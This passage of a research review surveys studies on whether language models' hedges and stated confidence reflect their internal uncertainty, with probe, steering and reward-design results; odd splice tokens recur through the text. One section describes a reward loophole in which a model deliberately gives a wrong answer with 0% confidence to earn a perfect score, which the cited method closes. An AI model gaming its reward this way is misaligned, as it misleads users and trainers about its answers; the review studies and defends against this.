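| Mistral 7B, correlation | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B, refusals | 1.9% | 6.1% | 15.4% |

Refusals partly explain Llama's correlation of 0.05 between expressed doubt and semantic entropy, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the wording is just style. If Llama replies "I don't know" every time, its replies express a great deal of doubt, but their semantic entropy is zero because they all mean the same thing. Refusals can't explain all of it, since Mistral refused far less often and its correlations were also low. Llama's wording was still closely related to whether its answers were right. On PopQA, its average expressed doubt was 0.61 when it failed to give the right answer and 0.17 when it gave it.

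Ji and colleagues then used the direction to add doubt where semantic entropy was high. Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average over the three datasets. Its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and its right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

One weakness of the method is that $U$ and $C$ contain different questions. If the doubtful answers were mostly about obscure people, the direction could partly represent obscurity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) avoids this by giving the model each question with 11 different instructions about how confident to be. Miao and Ungar compare the high-confidence and low-confidence replies within each question before averaging over questions.

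### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar also looked for a direction that predicts accuracy. They sampled 50 answers to each question from models, without mentioning confidence in the prompt, and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

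The two probes used almost perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the probes' directions were about as different as two randomly chosen directions would be. Miao and Ungar found much the same when they compared sets of ten directions for each quantity.

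The relationship also depended on the prompt. With directions based on differences between averages, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence and fell to −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar think that solving the problem interferes with the rating. But their prompt asks for the rating first, so being asked for a solution seems to be enough to interfere, even before the model has written any of it.

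They used these results to correct the models' ratings. The accuracy probe first estimated the chance that the model would be right. The researchers then looked up how far to push the activations along the stated-confidence direction to get a matching rating. They applied that push in a separate run where the model only rated itself, and reported the average of 50 such ratings for each question.

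| Model | Calibration error on MATH, ordinary ratings | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need but fail to read it out. The researchers don't yet know whether this is also true of larger models.

A smaller study suggests that hedges in words may work differently from numerical ratings. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. If the premises rule out two boxes, the pencil "is" in the third, but if they rule out only one, it "might" be. When the premises left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and 80% when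 it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers broke the model's computation into features, each of which responds to a narrow range of inputs. A broad set of shared features produced answers that expressed certainty by default, while a small group of dedicated features produced "might" and "could". Strengthening 20 of the dedicated features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording. When the researchers suppressed them on puzzles where the model had rightly expressed doubt, the doubt disappeared every time. Changing randomly chosen features had no such effect.

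The same 20 features also turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but they corrected only one of 241 numerical ratings. In those ratings, the model was giving the top score a probability of about 95%. A result about a model's numerical confidence may therefore not apply to its use of words like "perhaps".

The puzzles are also evidence that models don't only copy hedging as a style. The genre and audience stayed the same, and adding one premise was usually enough to change "might" to "is". But the doubt depended on the premises in the prompt, not on gaps in the model's memory. A model could learn from ordinary text to write "might" when either of two boxes is possible, yet be unable to tell that it has forgotten when a bridge was built.

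### Imitation or a poor readout

A separate direction for wording doesn't show that the wording is imitation. A model that can write both brochures and history articles needs to be able to change its tone without changing what it knows, even if its ordinary hedges are faithful. Two perpendicular directions can also carry related information. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions for accuracy and stated confidence, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The correlation between the two signals is

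$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma u)(v^\top\Sigma v)}}.$$

Activations along $u$ and $v$ can be highly correlated even when the two directions are perpendicular. In a toy model with two activations, one could represent accuracy and the other stated confidence. Their directions would be perpendicular, but if the two activations usually rose and fell together, their correlation might be 0.8.

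The steering result doesn't prove that a poor readout is the explanation either. The researchers use a probe to read the accuracy signal, then set the rating to match. This would work just as well on a model that had learned its ratings entirely by imitation, as long as the probe could find an accuracy signal. Miao and Ungar also found that directions from base models can steer the ratings of the versions trained to follow instructions. This shows that the control for stated confidence survives further training, but not that the model connects it to accuracy.

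*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives somewhat better evidence for a readout. The researchers changed the model's activations at different points in the text and measured the effect on the confidence it later stated. Changes just after the answer had a marked effect, while changes at the answer's first token had none. They conclude that the model works out its confidence around the end of the answer, stores it there, and retrieves it when it has to state a figure. This counts against the idea that the model just picks a suitable-sounding number when asked. But the stored figure could still be based on the style of the question.

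An experiment that varied knowledge and style separately could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would invent several hundred bridges and tunnels and train a model on plain lists of their dates, with half the dates repeated many times and half appearing only once or twice. The model would also train on articles about other bridges and tunnels, in which writers on bridges hedge everything, even undisputed facts, and writers on tunnels hedge nothing. The test dates should not be hedged, because a source's doubt about a date is a reason to doubt it. The researchers would then ask for the dates in a neutral setting and sample several answers to each question to confirm that the model knew the frequently repeated dates better. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern each explanation predicts.

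| Test date | Hedged answers if the model copies | If it reads out its doubt well | If it reads out its doubt poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, often repeated | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Bridge, rarely repeated | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| Tunnel, often repeated | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Tunnel, rarely repeated | 10% | 80% | 25% |

A real model would probably show both effects, and the experiment would measure the size of each. The researchers could then intervene on the accuracy direction and re-sample, as in the river bridge example. Miao and Ungar instead intervened on the stated-confidence direction, which should change the ratings under either explanation. If the wording follows the accuracy signal only weakly, the model has a poor readout of that signal.

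The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the readout is poor but consistent, developers may only need to adjust the scale, for example by treating the model's mild hedges as strong ones. If the hedges are imitation, adjusting the scale won't help, because the model would still hedge about the bridges it knows and sound certain about the tunnels it doesn't. Developers would have to train the model to connect its wording to its knowledge.

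## Whether models know more about themselves than how hard a question looks

A model can report its own state only if that state contains something particular to the model. Suppose the bridge model's internal signal reflects only that the dates of small-town bridges are obscure. Its "I'm not sure" would then mean much the same as "models usually get this one wrong", which developers could learn by testing other models. Training the model with a scoring rule wouldn't help, because a scoring rule can't add self-knowledge that the model lacks.

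An outsider can estimate a model's chances of answering correctly by asking other models, to see how hard the question is, and by checking the model's past results, to see whether it is weak on local history. Privileged self-knowledge is information about a model's reliability that the model has and an outsider lacks. In the river bridge example, it might be whether this model has the date in its memory.

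### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They first sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, for example, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output that computed P(IK) from its activations at the end of the question, and trained the model and this output together on the labels.

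A 52-billion-parameter model's estimates of its chance of knowing the answer worked well on new trivia questions. When one question it usually got right and one it usually got wrong were picked at random, the first had the higher estimate in 86% of cases. Without further training, the figure was 93% for arithmetic, 69% for writing Python functions and 61% for guessing the last word of a passage, though the probabilities were often much too low. The estimates also rose when relevant information was provided. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about it came before the question.

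A model that only judged difficulty could do nearly all of this, because an article containing the answer makes the question easier for any model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry and tested it on trivia questions that only one of two models got right. The models, A and B, each had 12 billion parameters and the same design, but different pretraining data.

| Questions | Average estimate from A | Average estimate from B |
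|---|---|---|
| The 650 that A alone answered correctly | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| The 826 that B alone answered correctly | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher estimates to the questions it got right. A shared sense of difficulty can't explain this, because it would make both models give higher estimates to the same questions. But the differences are small, and each model had trained on its own results, so it could have learned which topics it was good at, as could an outsider with the same results.

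They therefore also trained each model to predict the other's success. A and B predicted A's results equally well, each ranking questions correctly 86.3% of the time. For B's results, B ranked questions correctly 87.2% of the time and A 84.6%. Only B had an advantage in predicting itself, and it was small.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

Later studies turned this swap into a standard control, which has four steps.

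1. The model under test answers a set of questions, and the researchers mark the answers.
2. They train a predictor to foresee those marks from the model's own activations as it reads each question.
3. They give the same questions to a different model and train another predictor on that model's activations. It also has to foresee the marks of the model under test.
4. They compare the two predictors on new questions.

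Both predictors learn from the same marks, so both can pick up how hard a question is and which subjects the model is bad at. If the predictor with access to the model's own activations does better, the model may have privileged self-knowledge. Or it may just represent questions in more useful detail, in which case it should be better at predicting other models too. Researchers can check this by swapping which model is predicted.

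Researchers can also fine-tune the whole model to predict whether an answer will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B this way on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors were also given the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the material, and concluded that models have little or no privileged information about whether they are right.

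The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always output "yes" would also be about 78% accurate. The two accuracies could match because neither predictor learned to pick out Llama's errors. Comparing how well each predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones would be more informative.

Another of their experiments does use that measure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results of eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Given a right and a wrong answer from Llama, the Qwen model rated the right one higher 89% of the time. A version trained only on Llama's results did so 86% of the time. The larger training set also had more examples, but other models' mistakes evidently helped to predict Llama's, which suggests that the models share many of their mistakes.

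### Questions on which models differ

When models share most of their errors, self-knowledge can be hard to detect. Suppose 100 questions about the dates of bridges all look equally hard. Models A and B each know 50 of the dates, including 40 that they both know, and each can tell perfectly which dates it knows. A predictor that reads B's state and guesses that A knows whatever B knows will be right about A on 80 questions, without any access to A's memory. It will be wrong on the 20 questions that only one of the models can answer, whereas a predictor that reads A's own state will be right on all 100.

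Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for this pattern in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and later added one with 32 billion. Pairs of the three smaller models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The researchers trained their predictors on all the questions, then scored them again on only those where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often predictors using the model's own activations ranked a right answer above a wrong one than the best predictors using another model's activations.

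| Model under test | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, models differ | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, models differ | MATH, models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +1.8 | +3.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.0 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.0 | +2.2 | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.9 |

On both factual sets, every model had a small, statistically significant advantage where the models differed. On a third factual set, Mintaka, only Llama had a significant advantage. These results are averages over the models' layers. When each predictor used its best layer, the advantage on TriviaQA ranged from 1.2 to 8.1 points. In mathematics, the outsiders did about as well or better.

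The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a memory. In mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends mostly on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model, while memory for facts varies more from model to model.

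The bridge example also shows why these gaps exaggerate the value of self-knowledge. An outsider's knowledge of its own memory helps it on the many questions where the models agree, and misleads it where they disagree. Testing only the questions where they disagree leaves out the cases where that knowledge helps. The gaps on factual questions are therefore good evidence that models have private information, but they don't reliably show how much it would help a user. Across all TriviaQA questions, three of the four models had no advantage. Because the test favoured finding a gap, the lack of one in mathematics is more convincing.

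### What models say about their own chances

Even if a model's activations contain private information, its statements may not. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict, yes or no, whether they could solve a problem before they tried it. One set of questions came from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, with the passages removed. A single difficulty scale shared by all the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in their replies. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

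The researchers then compared the models in pairs to see whether, when one said yes to a question and the other said no, the one that said yes did better. On SQuAD, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037, where 0 means no relation, and it disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. Overall accuracy matters because if a strong model usually says yes and a weak one usually says no, their answers will predict which of them does better, even if neither can tell which questions it will do well on.

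Mathematics at first seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that remained among equally accurate models. But the correlation came mostly from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason, and some models with this training were solving the problems while deciding whether they could. Trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it, and the resulting confidence may well be useful, but it doesn't show that the model knew its chances beforehand.

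Moran and Whiting also asked a few models the same yes-or-no questions 20 times each and used the share of yes replies as a finer measure of confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average opinion of all the models predicted a model's results better than its own replies did, and in the seventh the two were about equal. On SQuAD, the consensus ranked Claude 3 Haiku's successes above its failures 75% of the time, while Haiku's own replies did so 62% of the time.

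These results are compatible with the small factual advantage in models' activations. A single yes or no is a crude measure that could easily miss a weak signal, and the two studies used mostly different models. Models may also have private information that doesn't affect what they say. The nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence are consistent with this but don't prove it.

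### How much difficulty shows in a model's behaviour

Agreement among a model's own answers also partly reflects how hard other models find the question. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured how hard a group of eight models found 1,000 competition mathematics problems, leaving out whichever model they were examining.

They compared each problem's difficulty with several signals from the model being tested. One signal was how often the model's answers disagreed across seven versions of the problem that differed in wording, layout or language but not in meaning. The table gives average rank correlations with population difficulty for the two problem sets, HARP and E2H-AMC.

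| Signal | HARP, all problems | HARP, model was right | E2H-AMC, all problems | E2H-AMC, model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across versions | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Average uncertainty over the next token | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The correlations for the first three signals remained fairly strong even among problems the model had solved. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem about complex numbers that 75% of the models got wrong. Across the seven rewritten versions, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and no readable answer twice. If it had reported this instability as doubt, it would have questioned a right answer but correctly warned that the problem was hard.

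A correlation of about 0.5 is too low to treat a model's instability as just a measure of difficulty. But the variation that difficulty doesn't explain may be noise rather than self-knowledge, because seven versions give a noisy measure of instability and the difficulty scores are noisy too. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty scores for HARP had a correlation of only 0.52. To find out whether the unexplained variation reflects something about the model, researchers would have to test whether it predicts the model's errors on equally difficult questions.

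### Holding difficulty constant

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, ran such a test on stated confidence. They had four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, work through nine sets of tasks, from exam questions to repairing software. For each task, they counted how many of the other three models succeeded, and they compared a model's right and wrong answers only between tasks with the same count.

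They also tested giving a model access to its own record. The method finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. The model also reads past cases and states its confidence again. The final figure is the average of this new confidence and the calculated success rate. The table shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

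| Source of the confidence | All tasks | Equally difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first statement | 77% | 74% |
| The method using its record | 84% | 79% |

Stated confidence kept most of its ability to pick out right answers after the control, so the models seem to have been reporting more than difficulty, at least as measured by how many of the other three models succeeded. But that measure is coarse. If half of all models can solve one task and 80% can solve another, the chance that exactly two of three independent models succeed is 37.5% for the first task and 38.4% for the second. Tasks with the same count can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty, and some of the 74% may come from those differences.

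The models also rated themselves after finishing the task, whereas Moran and Whiting mostly asked beforehand. A finished solution may contain gaps or contradictions that reveal an error, and an outsider who reads it can notice them too. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. So a model's confidence can reflect its particular attempt, not just the question, without depending on information that only the model has.

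The same applies to a model's record of marked answers. When Zhang and colleagues used another model's record for the same tasks, the method's ranking of right and wrong answers got worse by 3 to 6 points on five of six datasets. A model's failures are therefore partly specific to that model, but anyone who has kept its marked answers can look them up. A developer who wants confidence to match a model's chance of being right can use the record without settling whether the model has any self-knowledge.

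### Fame and familiarity

For factual questions, a model could judge its chances of being right by how familiar the subject is. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with 200 PopQA questions, half about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views in the dataset and half about those with the fewest. Eight models read documents that gave a wrong answer, reasoned about the question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones.

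Among the obscure subjects, small differences in fame were not correlated with a model's confidence (−0.005). Whether the model knew the fact before seeing the document was weakly correlated with its confidence (0.134), accounting for about 2% of the variation. Across all the questions, some models' confidence followed fame more closely, while others' followed prior knowledge more closely.

| Model | Correlation of confidence with fame | Correlation of confidence with knowing the fact |
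|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The last three models' confidence followed fame more than knowledge. A user who asks one of them for an obscure detail of Beethoven's life may get a confident answer mainly because Beethoven is famous. The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so small differences between them mean little. The ratings may also partly reflect confidence in the document. Even the 0.134 isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could simply be more confident about kinds of fact that are easier to guess. An obscure person's occupation, for example, is probably easier to guess than the director of an obscure film.

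Work on models' internals suggests why a model's confidence might track how famous an entity is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. They found directions in the activations that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. These directions affected whether the chat version of the model refused to answer, although the autoencoders had been trained on the base version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training used a mechanism the model already had. The directions also disrupted the parts of the model that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

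Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) proposes a related mechanism, in which the model's default is a "can't answer" response that a familiar name switches off.

This would be real but limited self-knowledge, because the signal depends on whether this model has learned to recognize the name, not on whether it knows the fact the user wants. If the river bridge were in Oxford instead of a small town, the model would recognize the city, the default refusal would switch off, and the model might give a year it had never learned. An outside observer would also have trouble telling this signal from the question's difficulty, because names that one model knows well are usually familiar to other models. Ashuach and colleagues found that their predictors achieved a substantial part of their success using only the names and nouns in a factual question.

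### Facts, reasoning and a cleaner test

On factual questions, the evidence supports a modest amount of privileged self-knowledge in models' activations, but it doesn't yet show that much of this reaches what they say. On reasoning problems, no study here found that models have an advantage over outsiders before they start working. A model may have good reason to doubt its answer to a mathematics problem because its attempt went badly, but anyone who read the attempt could doubt the answer for the same reason. These conclusions are firmest for the models whose activations researchers have compared, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The strongest current models could differ, and outside researchers can test only what those models say.

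Real questions make it hard to separate what a model remembers from how famous the subject is or how difficult the question is, but researchers could do so with invented questions. They could make up 2,000 bridges and train two copies of a model on articles that mention every bridge equally often. A coin toss for each copy and bridge would decide whether the articles include the bridge's date. All the names would then be equally familiar, and neither the question nor the other copy's state would reveal which dates a copy had learned. An outside predictor could do no better than chance at identifying those dates when tested on bridges left out of the predictor's training. If a predictor using the copy's own activations did better, the copy would have privileged self-knowledge. Researchers could then ask the copy for its confidence to measure how much of that knowledge it can express.

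A similar test for reasoning could use invented procedures, such as rules for rearranging made-up symbols. Each copy would practise a random half of the procedures and only read plain descriptions of the rest. The researchers would then show it a new problem and ask for its confidence immediately, before it could work anything out. They would have to test the predictors on procedures missing from the predictors' training data, because otherwise an outsider could learn from the marks which procedures the copy had practised.

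## Which target each training method teaches

Training largely determines how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches the user. Developers can find out what a training method teaches by checking what would change the score of a hedge. If "I'm fairly sure" scores higher when the model's samples agree, training ties the phrase to the model's own state, and if it scores higher when the answer is right, training ties it to the model's record of being right. If neither affects the score, training may still change how the model hedges. In a study by Gani and colleagues, for example, a Llama model began to sound hesitant after imitating another model's reasoning.

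### Matching hedges to the model's own samples

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which adapts the usual faithfulness test to make training data.

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. For each answer, a separate program finds the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
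3. A fixed table converts that share into a hedge, from "impossible" (up to 0.1) to "certain" (above 0.9), following research on how people read such phrases.
4. Another language model works the hedge into the answer.
5. The original model trains on all ten hedged answers.

The method needs no answer key. Because each answer appears in the training data as often as the model gave it, training should change the wording but not the answers. With the 20 samples for the river bridge, the training data would look like this:

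| Answer | Times given | Share of the other 19 that agree | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 12 | 0.58 | "likely" |
| 1928 | 5 | 0.21 | "unlikely" |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.11 | "almost impossible" |

When asked when something was built, the trained model would sometimes reply, "It is almost impossible that they built it in 1934." A 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model called 54% of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". When few samples agree, the model lacks a reliable answer, but these phrases suggest it has good evidence that the answer is false. "I'm only guessing, but perhaps 1934" would describe its uncertainty better. Eikema and colleagues also tried a milder set of phrases, including "doubtful" and "maybe", which worked at least as well.

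FUT raised the model's faithfulness score on PopQA (cMFG) from 0.52 to 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 it would get by always saying "fifty-fifty". But the trained model varied its hedges. If it had used the same mix of phrases at random, it would have scored about 0.63, estimated from the middle of each phrase's range, so its choice of hedge carried information about its samples.

*MetaFaith* (2025) aims at the same target without training. It prompts the model to reflect on its own confidence and hedge accordingly, so it works with any model that follows instructions. But the model gets no feedback on whether its hedges match its samples. When Liu and colleagues compared methods on ten datasets, MetaFaith raised the average cMFG* of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.67, and accuracy fell from 31% to 28%.

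Liu and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning. The model states a confidence $c$ after each sentence, and the reward compares it with the agreement $g$ among the model's samples. A smaller term compares $c$ with whether the answer is right ($y$ is 1 or 0). For an answer of one sentence, the part of the reward that depends on $c$ is

$$12\,\bigl[1-(c-g)^2\bigr]+\bigl[1-(c-y)^2\bigr].$$

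If agreement is $g$ and the chance of being right is $p$, the best confidence to state is $(12g+p)/13$. For the river bridge, with agreement of 0.6 and a record of 45%, this is 0.59. The method therefore teaches the model to report its own state, with a slight correction towards its record.

The model also predicts how faithful its stated confidence is. If an answer is more faithful than average, an accurate prediction can nearly double the weight of its advantage in training. Liu and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback. Qwen3-8B's average cMFG* was 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.83 with the feedback. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.77 and 0.84. A separate model can then turn the confidence numbers into hedges suited to the reader, without further training.

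### Samples marked against a key

Some methods start from the model's samples but use an answer key to set the confidence. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measure how widely a model's answers to a question spread in meaning. They then use other questions with marked answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the spread into a chance of error. A well-fitted curve would give the bridge answers a 55% chance of error, because answers with that much spread were right 45% of the time.

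The model then learns to state this figure. If it states $u$ and the target is $t$, the reward is

$$R=1-\max(0.05,\;|u-t|).$$

Using absolute distance doesn't push the model toward extreme figures here, because $t$ is a fixed probability rather than a right-or-wrong result. The model does best by stating a figure within 0.05 of $t$. The samples determine which questions get more doubt, and the record determines how much.

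In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the calibration error on trivia questions from 42% to 7%. A reward based on squared error against the answer key reduced it only to 16%, although the model trained with that reward was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (83% against 82%). In theory, squared error also leads to calibrated confidence, so the 16% suggests that training stopped short of the best policy.

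*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) teaches a model to track correctness, although it appears to teach the model to track its own state. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The model was then trained on its most common answer to each question, followed by a percentage based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. If it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, the label would be 5% even though its answers agreed perfectly.

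Cacioli registered the plan and the criteria for success before collecting any evaluation data. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't practise wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low percentages, and most of the remaining 1,107 had a label of 95%, so the model learned to say 95% almost every time. The experiment failed under the registered criteria. The model's chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 55% to 51%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

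With the filter removed and all 2,000 questions included, the ranking figure rose to 77%, while a control with shuffled percentages stayed at 50%. So the model had learned something from the labels besides their format. But this was an exploratory result from one model and one training run, and accuracy still fell to 50%. The model also used almost no percentages other than 5% and 95%. These separated better answers from worse ones but were far too extreme. Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time, and those marked 95% were right 77% of the time, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18.

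### Rewarding correct answers and calibrated confidence

Used alone, a squared-error reward has a loophole. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is $p$, the model does best by stating $q=p$, and its expected reward is then

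$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 45% chance of being right earns about 0.20 on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. If a logarithmic score replaced squared error, an answer with a 50% chance would earn −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that draw on two paragraphs of supplied text, with one or both paragraphs removed for many of the questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, gave an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward gave an accuracy of 62% and an error of 0.03. The model trained with the combined reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence figure, but most of the improvement in calibration came from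 the reward. Without the analysis, the error was 0.09, whereas adding an analysis to the ordinary model reduced its error only to 0.34.

Reinforcement learning can improve only on behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems before such training began. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior. If the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, training changes the score behind that choice in proportion to

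$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that value and $J$ is the model's average reward. Suppose the model is right 45% of the time on questions like the bridge, but says 95% in 98% of cases and 45% in the other 2%. The push towards 45% is then about 0.005. If it used the two figures equally often, the push would be about 0.06, or 13 times as strong. The model learns slowest when it is most set in its overconfidence.

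When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, the model's calibration error fell, but it got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It mostly gave one of a few high confidence figures. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence label halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If half the attempts succeed, the correct ones are labelled 75% and the wrong ones 25%. The model sees equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, but it is trained to reproduce the reasoning only from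 correct attempts. This avoids the problem with Cacioli's filter, because the model can learn low confidence from its failures without copying the mistakes. On average, the extra round improved both calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

### Rewarding what a listener concludes

Two methods from 2024 included the audience in training. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, by Band and colleagues, trained models to write passages containing several claims. According to Eikema and colleagues, it combined supervised training on summaries of the model's samples with reinforcement learning, so that the hedges would match how often the claims were right. Damani and colleagues describe LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, as a game in which a speaker's reward depends on how confident it seems to a listener.

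The reward in such methods depends on what a listener concludes. Suppose a listener takes wording $w$ to mean a probability $r(w)$, and the reward is $-(r(w)-y)^2$. The model does best with the phrase whose $r(w)$ is closest to its chance of being right. For the bridge, that might be "possible", which people take to mean 42% on average. This combines two of the positions on doubt, because people's usage determines the phrase but the doubt it conveys is still about whether the answer is right. If the listener is another model that reads "possible" differently from people, the speaker will learn the wrong phrase for human readers.

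The main methods and results are as follows.

| Method | Training signal | What its doubt tracks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUT (Eikema and colleagues) | Hedges matched to agreement among samples | The model's own state | cMFG from 0.52 to 0.78 |
| *MetaFaith* | None, only a prompt | The model's own state | cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.67 |
| Metacognitive feedback (Liu and colleagues) | Agreement among samples, with a small term for correctness | Mostly the model's own state | cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.84 |
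| Jenane and colleagues | Spread of samples, converted to a chance of error | The record at that spread | Calibration error from 42% to 7% |
| Cacioli | Number of right answers in ten samples | Correctness | Ranking of right above wrong answers from 55% to 77%, after the rescue |
| Damani and colleagues | Right answers and squared error | Correctness | Calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning |
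| Wang and colleagues | Balanced confidence labels before reinforcement learning | Correctness | Calibration error on new kinds of task from 31% to 18%, with Damani and colleagues' reward |

### The same wrong answer 19 times in 20

The targets conflict most when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose the bridge model has learned the copied error and answers 1913 in 19 of 20 samples and the correct year, 1931, in the other.

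FUT would label each of the 19 wrong answers "certain", since 18 of the other 19 samples agree with it. It would label the right answer "impossible". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent a model from being confidently wrong. In their view, earlier training should make the model's knowledge accurate, and their method should make the model report that knowledge honestly.

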